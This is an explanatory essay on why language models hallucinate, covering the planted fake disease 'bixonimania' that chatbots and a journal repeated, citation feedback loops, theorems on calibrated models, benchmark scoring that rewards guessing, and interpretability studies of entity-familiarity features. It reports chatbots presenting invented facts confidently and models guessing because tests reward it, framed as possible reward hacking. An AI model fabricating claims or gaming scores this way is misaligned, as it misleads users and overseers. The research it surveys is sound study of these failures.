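Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text gets from the web into a chatbot's answers. In early 2024 her team invented bixonimania, a discolouration around the eyes supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Between March and May they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted without peer review) about it. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and his university does not exist. One paper stated that it was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

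Chatbots began presenting bixonimania, an invented disease, as real almost at once. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 Nature investigation, gives examples from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

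The first blog post had appeared only in mid-March. Developers need months to collect text, train a model and release it, so the April answers almost certainly came from live search. Some questions used the word "bixonimania", and a search for a word that nobody else has used will return only the invented pages. Others asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light without giving the name. In those cases the model can't have made up a description to suit an unfamiliar word, so the name must have come from the planted text. In a related finding, Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' references to Kremlin disinformation to gaps in the available information, not to manipulation of the models.

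Researchers then repeated the error in a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in Cureus that November, studied dark circles under the eyes in 250 patients at a hospital in India. In a paragraph on screen time, it called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second preprint. Whether or not an AI tool suggested the reference, anyone who read the preprint's methods would have seen that its patients were invented. Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026.

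It is less clear whether the disease also entered any model through training. Osmanovic Thunström thinks it did. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she traces the spread to Common Crawl and argues that the journal article made the models more likely to treat the disease as real. But she also mentions that chatbots take in live information from the internet, and she describes no test that separates this route from training. A simple test would be to turn off search and ask two models about the disease, one whose training text ends before March 2024 and one whose training text ends later.

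Chatbots were still suggesting bixonimania in 2025, when the posts were old enough to be in training data. These later answers could plausibly have come from training, but search would explain them just as well. Search would also explain why several AI systems began giving corrected answers after Nature's report, since new search results can change answers without retraining. Osmanovic Thunström adds that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions before the invented one.

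### When models learn from other models

Fabricated citations could spread in a similar way without anyone planting them. A chatbot generates a plausible citation to a paper that does not exist, and an author copies it into a manuscript. Once a journal publishes the manuscript, its reference list can enter the next model's training data, where the invented paper looks like any other cited work. That model then gives the title a higher probability.

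There is good evidence for the first steps of this loop, in which models invent citations and some of these get published. Chauhan cites a 2026 audit of surgical information in which about a third of the references from the worst models were fabricated or unverifiable. Fabricated citations have also appeared in published documents, including government reports. The evidence for the last step is weak, because none of these accounts traces an invented citation from one model through the literature into another model's answers. Chauhan estimates that AI systems for scientific research could amplify distortions in the literature by a factor of 2.18, the product of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for automated review. Other research informed these values, but none was measured in a working system, so the estimate is only an illustration.

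Like other scattered errors, an invented citation that appears once in the training data will have little effect on a large model. The danger is greater when thousands of people ask the same chatbot similar questions and get the same invented title, because the false statements are then consistent.

Machine-written text can also crowd out rare facts. Suppose one document in a collection of 1,000 mentions a certain side effect. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, and the developer trains the next model on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If none does, later models trained in the same way cannot recover the fact. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse. In this example, the fact would stay in the collection if the developer added the new documents to the original 1,000 instead of replacing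 them.

A similar narrowing can happen through search, without any training. The company Graphite ran 1,528 simulations in which a search-enabled model retrieved pages it had written. In 79.6% of them, the model ended up giving essentially the same response every time. Ordinary search results include pages by people and other models, so this is closer to a worst case than to normal use.

Machine-written text can also improve a model. Developers use it routinely in post-training, and self-distillation, described earlier, works on a similar principle. Whether the text helps depends largely on whether anything checks it first. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and a checking program accepts 95% of the right answers but only 10% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted answers will be right, so the next model will learn from better text than the first one wrote, although 22% of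 the answers will be discarded.

Calderon and colleagues used this approach to write their test questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out facts from Wikipedia and wrote questions about them. A later step checked the questions against Google Search and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed. Only about 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts survived, but a manual check then rejected fewer than 2% of those. This shows how accurate machine-written text can be after checking, but these were test questions, not training text, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from such text.

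On this evidence, the feedback loop is a real risk where nobody checks the text, but it is a poor basis for predicting that models in general will get worse. A program that looks up whether a cited paper exists would catch most invented titles, but it would have passed the bixonimania preprint, which did exist.

### What cleaning achieves and what it costs

Removing bad examples has helped most clearly in fine-tuning, as in the earlier experiments that dropped unknown facts. For pretraining, Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents containing true information, and their results suggest that a model largely loses the ability to state a fact when its supporting documents are removed. Deleting every page that states a falsehood should have the same effect on the model's ability to repeat it.

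Finding those pages is difficult. The researchers had sampled only 100 questions from each band of document counts, but deleting the matching documents removed about 30% of the collection, because the program matched names, not statements. A misinformation filter can make the same mistake if it deletes every page that mentions both vaccines and autism, including those that explain why the supposed link is false. A more precise filter has to check each statement against a reliable source, which takes a lot of computation across trillions of tokens and is impossible where no such source exists.

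Over-filtering also makes rare facts rarer. BLOOM's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points as the number of relevant documents grew a thousandfold, or roughly ten doublings. If each doubling raised accuracy equally, a filter that halved the documents about a subject would have lowered the model's accuracy on questions about it by about three points.

Cleaner or fuller text can fix only some of the errors in the best recent models. When Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, over seven in ten of its errors concerned facts it had stored but failed to recall, and for stronger models the proportion was higher still. Better text would help more with errors that come from retracted papers and one-sided literatures, where the model may recall exactly what it read. Chauhan proposes databases of negative results, tests of whether a system recognises retracted work, and compulsory disclosure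 of training data. Without disclosure, outsiders can't check how well a developer has cleaned its data. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, for example, so Kandpal and colleagues had to estimate the document counts from a different collection.

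## Why error-free training data would not be enough

Even if a developer could remove every false statement from the training text, the pretrained model would still make some up. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for facts that follow no pattern, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof in 2025 to cover prompts, "I don't know" answers and other kinds of error. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Nature in May.

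The proof cannot cover every model, because some make no errors. A model that always answers "I don't know" never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only repeats sentences from error-free training text. But both are poor at predicting new text, which is the aim of pretraining. The theorem therefore covers calibrated models, which match the distribution of real text in one limited respect.

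### Judging a statement and generating one

The 2025 proof compares generating text with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this task too, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The researchers treat the model as accepting a statement if that probability is above a set threshold. They then show that a model that gets many of these decisions wrong must also generate many errors.

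Suppose that all text consists of correct statements of 100 people's birthdays, with each person mentioned equally often. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so there are *V* = 100 valid statements and *E* = 36,400 possible errors. The training sample includes the birthdays of only 80 people. The model has memorised these and gives each a probability of 1/100, which matches how often it occurs in all text. It has learned the names of the other 20 people but not their birthdays, so it spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of them. Each of those 7,300 statements gets a probability of 1/36,500.

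The threshold is 1/*E*, here 1/36,400, so the model accepts the 80 memorised birthdays and rejects everything else. Half of the test consists of valid statements in their usual proportions, and the other half of errors picked at random. The model correctly rejects all the errors, but it also rejects the true birthdays of the 20 people, which make up a fifth of the valid half. It therefore gets 10% of the test wrong. According to the theorem, the error rate of its generated text is at least

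*err* ≥ 2 × *mis* − *V*/*E* − δ.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| *err* | Probability that the model generates an error | 19.9% |
| *mis* | Share of the test that the model gets wrong | 10% |
| *V*/*E* | Number of valid statements divided by number of plausible errors | 0.3% |
| δ | Gap between the accepted statements' share of the model's output and their share of real text | 0 (both are 80%) |

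The minimum is 19.7%, slightly below the actual rate of 19.9%.

The proof deals separately with the two kinds of mistake in the test. One is accepting an error, which the model does only if it gives that error a probability above 1/*E*. Each error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, so the model generates accepted errors at least twice as often as they occur there.

The other mistake is to reject a valid statement. Valid statements make up half the test, so the rejected ones make up twice as large a share of real text as they do of the test, which is 20% in the example. Statements below the threshold make up the same share of the model's output, give or take the gap δ. At most *V* of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/*E*, so together the valid ones make up at most *V*/*E* of the output. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

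The same inequality holds when the model answers questions. Here *V* is the largest number of valid answers to any one question, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong ones. When the question asks for a birthday, the right date and "I don't know" both count as valid and the other 364 dates are wrong, so the correction *V*/*E* is 2/364, or about half a percentage point.

### Why calibration matters

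A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The theorem requires a much weaker form of calibration, because δ compares the model with real text at only one threshold. Even a model that gives every statement the same probability, whether true or false, has a δ of zero.

Pretraining keeps δ small because, as in the earlier birthplace example, the −log *p* penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If the model gave the 80 memorised birthdays 90% of its probability instead of 80%, its error rate would fall to about 10%, but δ would be 0.1 and the average penalty on new text would rise by 0.04. If it never mentioned the other 20 people, it would make no errors, but the penalty would be infinite if new text mentioned one of them.

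Kalai and colleagues prove the general version. If the probabilities of all accepted statements are scaled up or down together, the penalty's initial rate of change has magnitude δ. Whenever δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the penalty, so a model that has finished learning should have a small δ.

There is little direct evidence on commercial models. Both papers reprint a 2023 chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 is now obsolete, and Kalai and Vempala note that choosing among given options differs from generating statements. Still, the chart suggests that the premise fits pretrained models better than the finished assistants people use.

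### Facts that appear only once

In the example, we knew that a fifth of the birthday statements were about people missing from the training sample. A developer can't count this share directly but can estimate it with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If we take one birthday statement out of the sample and treat it as the next one to arrive, it is about someone new only if that person's birthday appears nowhere else in the sample. The share of statements that appear exactly once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

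This follows from the algebra. A person who accounts for a share *p* of all birthday statements is absent from the sample with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and so adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*N* to the expected missing share. That person appears exactly once with probability *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1), and so adds *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) to the expected share of singletons (items that appear once). Summed over all people, the two quantities differ by at most 1/*N*.

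The next step is to show that no training method can do better than chance on the missing people. Kalai and colleagues assume that birthdays are random and unrelated to one another. Since a missing birthday can't influence training, we can imagine that somebody draws the date afterwards. Suppose the model accepts 10% of the possible dates for a missing person. It will reject the right date 90% of the time and accept 10% of the wrong dates, which gives an average of 50% on a test that is half valid and half wrong. Any other acceptance rate also gives 50%. Doubling this, as the inequality requires, gives the whole missing share, which the singletons estimate. With a probability of at least 99%,

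*err* ≥ *sr* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *sr*, the singleton rate, is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by *N*. The third term allows for an unrepresentative sample.

If 20% of the birthday statements appear only once in the training data, a calibrated base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get about 20% of birthday questions wrong, or more if it has other weaknesses. The guaranteed minimum error rate depends on the sample size. With δ at zero, it is 18.0% for 100 million birthday statements and 7.7% for a million, but there is no guaranteed minimum for a thousand.

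A simple method has an error rate close to this minimum, so no one could prove a much higher one. The method memorises every birthday in the sample and picks a random date for everyone else. It outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that answer appears in the training text. With 100 million statements and a singleton rate of 20%, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

The predicted errors concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. A model can memorise a birthday that appears once, and the number of these singletons only indicates how many other birthdays are missing. The 20% is a share of statements rather than people. Suppose a sample mentions 40 celebrities' birthdays 20 times each and 200 other people's birthdays once each. The singleton rate is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, although five in six people appear only once. The prediction holds if users ask about people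 in the same proportions as the text mentions them.

A larger collection of training text does not necessarily have a smaller share of singletons, the facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that this share often stays constant as a collection grows when a few items are very common and most are rare. Public meeting notes, for example, contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere. The regional vacancy rate that appears in a single PDF is one such fact, and the training text may lack many similar figures altogether.

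This theorem does not make fabricated citations in a policy report unavoidable. A published article usually appears in several indexes, on its authors' web pages and in other papers' reference lists, so few articles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical need for a model to invent titles. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause, but the more recent finding that frontier models store most Wikipedia facts and often fail to recall them points to failed recall instead.

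The bound also leaves out systematic facts, which *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes as facts that follow from underlying rules. A model that has learned to compare numbers can correctly state that 17 is less than 124,398 even if nobody has written this before.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested experimentally how singletons, calibration and hallucination are related. The strength of each effect varied considerably with the model's type and capacity and with the data, so the study's conclusions are only qualitative. The singleton rate is therefore a poor predictor of a particular chatbot's error rate.

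### Errors that are not about missing facts

The first inequality also covers models that have enough data but can't represent the pattern in it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both. If the two prompts are equally common and these are the only possible answers, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

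Modern models have subtler limits of this sort. DeepSeek-V3 miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, counts them correctly by spelling the word out first. Training V3 on more facts about spelling would probably have helped less than having it spell the word out.

Other tasks are too hard for any practical computer. Nobody without the key can efficiently tell the right decryption of a securely encrypted message from a wrong one. A calibrated model trained on correct decryptions will therefore give wrong answers when asked for new ones, unless it breaks the encryption.

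### Systems that can decline to answer

Under the theorem, "I don't know" is a valid answer, but a calibrated model gives it only as often as it appears in the training text. People rarely write online that they don't know someone's birthday, so a model that imitates such text will usually supply a date.

Suppose the model in the first example answered "I don't know" whenever it would have guessed. This answer would make up 20% of its output but none of the real text, so δ would rise to 0.2. Both the minimum error rate and the actual rate would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system of this kind, with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and outputs "I don't know" for anything the database and calculator don't cover. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only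 for base models. In a talk on the paper, Vempala said post-training could in principle reduce them to zero.

Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, since a model that is far too confident in invented dates is badly calibrated and still wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, identify a simpler condition they call innovation, which is the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. A calibrated model whose training data lacks many facts must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, because nothing in the data distinguishes true new statements from false ones. If 10% of a model's output consists of new claims about birthdays, nearly all of those claims will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

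Das and Srivastava also show that more data can't eliminate hallucination as long as the model keeps making new statements. One of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds weakens as the training collection grows, and at some size it no longer guarantees any errors. The new bounds do not depend on the size of the collection. Like the original theorem, this result applies to arbitrary facts, where a new statement is no better than a guess.

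If a model can't reliably tell which of its answers are wrong, it can avoid errors only by withholding some correct answers too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) illustrates this with a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because a model can be right about its average accuracy and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper also cites a theorem by Kalavasis and others that reducing hallucinations below a certain level drastically narrows the range of what a model can produce. Neither result shows whether users would accept these losses in exchange for fewer errors.

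### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument to reach a broader conclusion. They imagine a world in which every question has exactly one right answer. A model hallucinates in this world if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

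The table shows the idea for three models and three questions with numerical answers. The "truth" for question 1 is model 1's answer plus one, for question 2 it is model 2's answer plus one, and for question 3 it is model 3's answer plus one.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 2 | **6** |
| Constructed truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

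This construction makes every model in the list wrong at least once, and it also works for an endless list that includes each model at each stage of its training. If the true answer to each question differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong infinitely often. The list can also contain just one model, so for any model there is some possible set of true answers that makes it wrong infinitely often.

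The proof constructs a truth solely to contradict the models, and that truth need not have anything to do with birthdays, court cases or housing. The theorem rules out a model that can learn every function a computer could calculate. Xu and colleagues name some real tasks that current models can't complete, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. At a length of 50, there are about a quadrillion strings, too many for any chatbot to print. But they acknowledge that their result does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing ability, and most factual questions from a policy analyst are of that kind.

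They also state two exceptions. A model that never answers never hallucinates, and the theorem does not cover models that use search engines, databases or other outside sources of information. (It does still apply to a model that declines some questions but answers others from outside its training data.)

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but dispute its practical importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that people almost never ask. Suppose half of the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words, an eighth are three words, and so on. Infinitely many possible questions have more than 20 words, but together they make up only about one in a million of the questions asked.

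A training method can provably bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, given enough correct examples of the questions people ask. The method memorises questions and answers. With enough data, it will have memorised nearly every question that comes up, and the remaining ones will be very rare.

Suzuki and colleagues admit that their method could require an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters, while pretraining collections contain trillions of tokens. They do not recommend the method and use it only to show that diagonalisation can't explain the errors people encounter. The reply succeeds on that point, but it gives no reason to expect a low error rate from a real collection, where the missing facts in Kalai and Vempala's theorem remain a problem. The two results are compatible because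 Kalai and Vempala's applies to a model with a limited sample, while Suzuki and colleagues' allows the sample to grow without limit.

Headlines tend to leave out these conditions. A Nature news headline in January 2025 said that AI hallucinations "can't be stopped", and a Scientific American headline in 2024 said that chatbots would never stop hallucinating. Surveys can give the same impression. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls hallucination "an innate limitation rooted in the very nature of computability" and concludes that developers should aim to manage it rather than eliminate it. The computability theorem is weak support for that aim, though the aim may well be sensible, because the same argument applies to any computer program that has to answer every question. The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper is also easy to misquote by dropping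 the word "calibrated", and the paper warns against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

### Objections to the assumptions

The 2025 theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, which is never true in practice. Kalai and colleagues argue that this assumption makes their result stronger, since a model that makes errors after perfect training should make at least as many after imperfect training. This is reasonable for false statements but less certain for other simplifications, and Kalai and Vempala concede that some features of real text might reduce hallucination. For instance, their mathematical model allows only one fact per document, and documents with several related facts might help a language model avoid errors.

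Another assumption is that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. According to the 2025 paper, error rates may be even higher when the two mixes differ. That is plausible if users ask about more obscure subjects, but the rate would be lower if they mostly ask about famous people. For example, the singleton rate for all birthdays would be a poor predictor of a chatbot's error rate if its users asked only for Einstein's.

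Real facts are also less random than the theorem requires. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model that learns the habit can correctly describe a lunch it never read about. Kalai and Vempala handle mild patterns with a weaker version of the bound, in which some missing facts may be more likely than others, but the guarantee shrinks as the patterns become stronger. Many policy figures are only partly predictable. A model could estimate a town's unemployment rate fairly well from the rates in neighbouring towns, yet still get the exact figure wrong.

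The theorem also classes every answer as valid or wrong, and counts "I don't know" as valid. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is false throughout, and there is no category for an imprecise answer such as "sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues call this a "false trichotomy" and defend it as an improvement on tests that recognise only right and wrong. They also leave out questions whose meaning depends on unstated context, such as one about "phones" from a user who means landlines.

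Calibration is also hard to measure. The 2023 definition depends on the probability a model gives each fact, however the fact is worded, and Kalai and Vempala accept that this is impossible to compute in practice for many models. The 2025 definition is easier to check, but checking it requires access to the training text and the model's probabilities, and outsiders usually have neither. An auditor with both can sample real and generated text and compare what share of each has a probability above the threshold.

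The most important gap is that the theorem alone can't explain why finished assistants still hallucinate, because post-training can break the calibration it relies on. Kalai and colleagues attribute these hallucinations to tests that reward guessing, which is a separate argument about incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that their analysis names both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but does not separate them empirically. It proposes comparing how a model responds to questions about obscure but real subjects and to questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply is different in each case, so missing knowledge would not easily explain a difference in its behaviour.

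## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to say when it does not know, and many do, but finished assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

### What a guess is worth

A typical test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. If it abstains by replying "I don't know", it earns nothing. Over 1,000 such questions, the guessing model scores about 2.7 points and makes about 997 false statements. A model that always abstains makes no false statements but ranks lower.

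Abstaining scores zero whatever the right answer is, but at least one answer must have some chance of being right. However small that chance, giving that answer has an expected score above zero, so it beats abstaining. The same holds for a model that can search the web, because it faces this choice whenever the search fails.

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten widely used benchmarks scored answers in 2025.

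| Benchmark | What earns the marks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The right option in a multiple-choice question | None |
| BBH | The right option or an exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5), Omni-MATH | A result that a language model judges equivalent to the correct one | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent result | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions, as checked by a program | None |
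| SWE-bench | A software repair that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A mark from 1 to 10 from a language model | Partial |

Under WildBench's marking guide, saying "I don't know" may score lower than a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations. When a language model does the marking, it also sometimes marks a confident wrong answer as correct, which further rewards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in OpenAI's summary of their 2025 paper that a scoreboard doesn't change a model by itself. It influences developers, who want good scores and train their models accordingly. This is plausible, but the paper argues for it without an experiment that changes the scoring. Scoring also can't be the whole explanation, because developers who face the same public benchmarks produce models that behave differently. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested whether models recognise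 obscure people, and found that some often answered "unknown" while others always produced a confident biography.

### Answering only above a stated confidence

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

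*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is zero when *p* equals *t*, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining above the threshold and a lower one below it. The table gives the expected score for three levels of confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
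| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at 67%.)

The results of two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much the rule can matter. Of every 100 questions, the older model, o4-mini, got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on one. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52. Applying the penalties to these results gives the following scores per 100 questions.

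| Model | Ordinary scoring | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | −51 | −201 | −651 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | −4 | −56 | −212 |

Under ordinary scoring, o4-mini scores higher than the other model even though it makes nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse the order. Both models score below zero at the three thresholds, so a program that always outputs "I don't know" would beat them. That comparison is harsh, because neither model's instructions mentioned a penalty.

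This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the test instructions. If it is there, one model can adjust its answers to do best at every threshold. Otherwise, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be. The instructions for some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have likewise stated that wrong answers lose marks.

The researchers would add thresholds to established tests such as SWE-bench instead of creating more hallucination tests, which developers can ignore. The values of *t* would be somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but a wrong figure does more harm in a minister's briefing than in a pub quiz, and the designers of a general test can't know where a model's answers will be used. The rule also works only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right.

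### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

Inside a model, each token has a long list of numbers that successive layers update. Researchers interpret these numbers with a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that rewrites the list as a sum of a few "features" chosen from many thousands. A feature often responds to something people can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Researchers can also "steer" the model by strengthening or weakening a feature while it runs, and see how the answer changes.

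In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that track whether a model knows an entity, using small open models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They tested basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost exclusively on one group. One was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

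When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smallest Gemma model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature changed refusals only slightly overall, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

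The unknown-entity feature also affects recall. Later layers normally draw facts about an entity from its name, but strengthening the feature made them give the name less weight, even when the entity was well known. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, and the same features also changed the chat version's behaviour. This suggests that post-training linked an existing signal of familiarity to a new behaviour, declining to answer.

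In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company has since replaced. Used as a plain text predictor, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". In its assistant role, it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers traced this reply partly to a group of "can't answer" features, which appears to switch on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for familiar names and known answers then suppress the group, as they did when the question was about Michael Jordan but not when it was about Batkin.

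Interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them in the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" instead of basketball. But strengthening the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

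The same team examined a false attribution. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some known-answer features were weakly active during the Karpathy question, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline that question too. The model apparently treated a familiar name as a known answer. If so, an analyst who asks for a study by a famous economist may be more likely to get a false citation than one who asks for a study by an obscure economist.

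A model can also be wrong about things it recognizes. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that extended the Gemma experiments beyond English, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering with the familiarity features still worked, even though the answer was false.

### Does the model rely on these features?

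Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but the model may not normally use it that way. Che and Li (2026) tested this on the smallest Gemma 2 model in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*. They first repeated the original experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities, and steering raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But the published method adds a change about twice the size of the model's whole internal state at that point.

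Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to a high value within its normal range, changing it only at the end of the entity's name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Setting the feature far outside its normal range raised abstention by 12 percentage points.

Next, they paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model abstained 27.7 points more often when the entity was unknown. If the feature caused this gap, copying its value from an unknown entity to its known partner should make the model abstain more, and the reverse copy should make it abstain less. The table shows how much of the gap each swap accounted for. Its last two rows use a broader measure, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown entities.

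| What the researchers copied | Share of gap reproduced | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature (Gemma) | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature (Gemma) | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference (Gemma) | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference (Llama) | 89% | 7% |

None of the effects in the first two rows was distinguishable from zero. The Llama result is odd because the average difference is nearly enough to trigger abstention, yet removing it has little effect. Later layers may compensate for the loss. The tests can detect real effects, since setting a separate "refusal" direction to a normal value raised refusals of ordinary instructions by 29 points.

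The two published features are therefore useful for controlling Gemma's behavior, but there is little evidence that its behavior normally depends on them. This doesn't refute the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which involves groups of features in a different model. But the Anthropic experiments also used unusually strong interventions, so the same doubt applies to them.

A model's internal state can distinguish invented names from real ones without causing the model to decline to answer. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal state that perfectly separates real entities from fake ones. Given "Capital of Norlandia?", the model was about to repeat the invented name. The part of its state that mostly carried this repetition was typically about 12 times larger than the detection signal. The detection signal also made the words that begin a refusal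 less likely.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, explain guessing by when a model chooses between answering and abstaining. They gave answerable and unanswerable questions to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model produced its first token, they compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of an abstention. The higher score matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. For 27% of the unanswerable questions, the answer word scored higher.

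The parts of the model that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which act mostly in the last fifth of the model and are often too weak to prevent an answer. Amplifying the parts that favour abstaining cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised needless abstentions on answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate unsupported answers. Removing the parts thought to favour answering made the models answer more often, the opposite of what would be expected.

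Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small program to classify questions as answerable or not, using the contributions of these parts. It was right for 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the model's own preference. The models therefore contain useful information about what they can't answer, but don't make full use of it.

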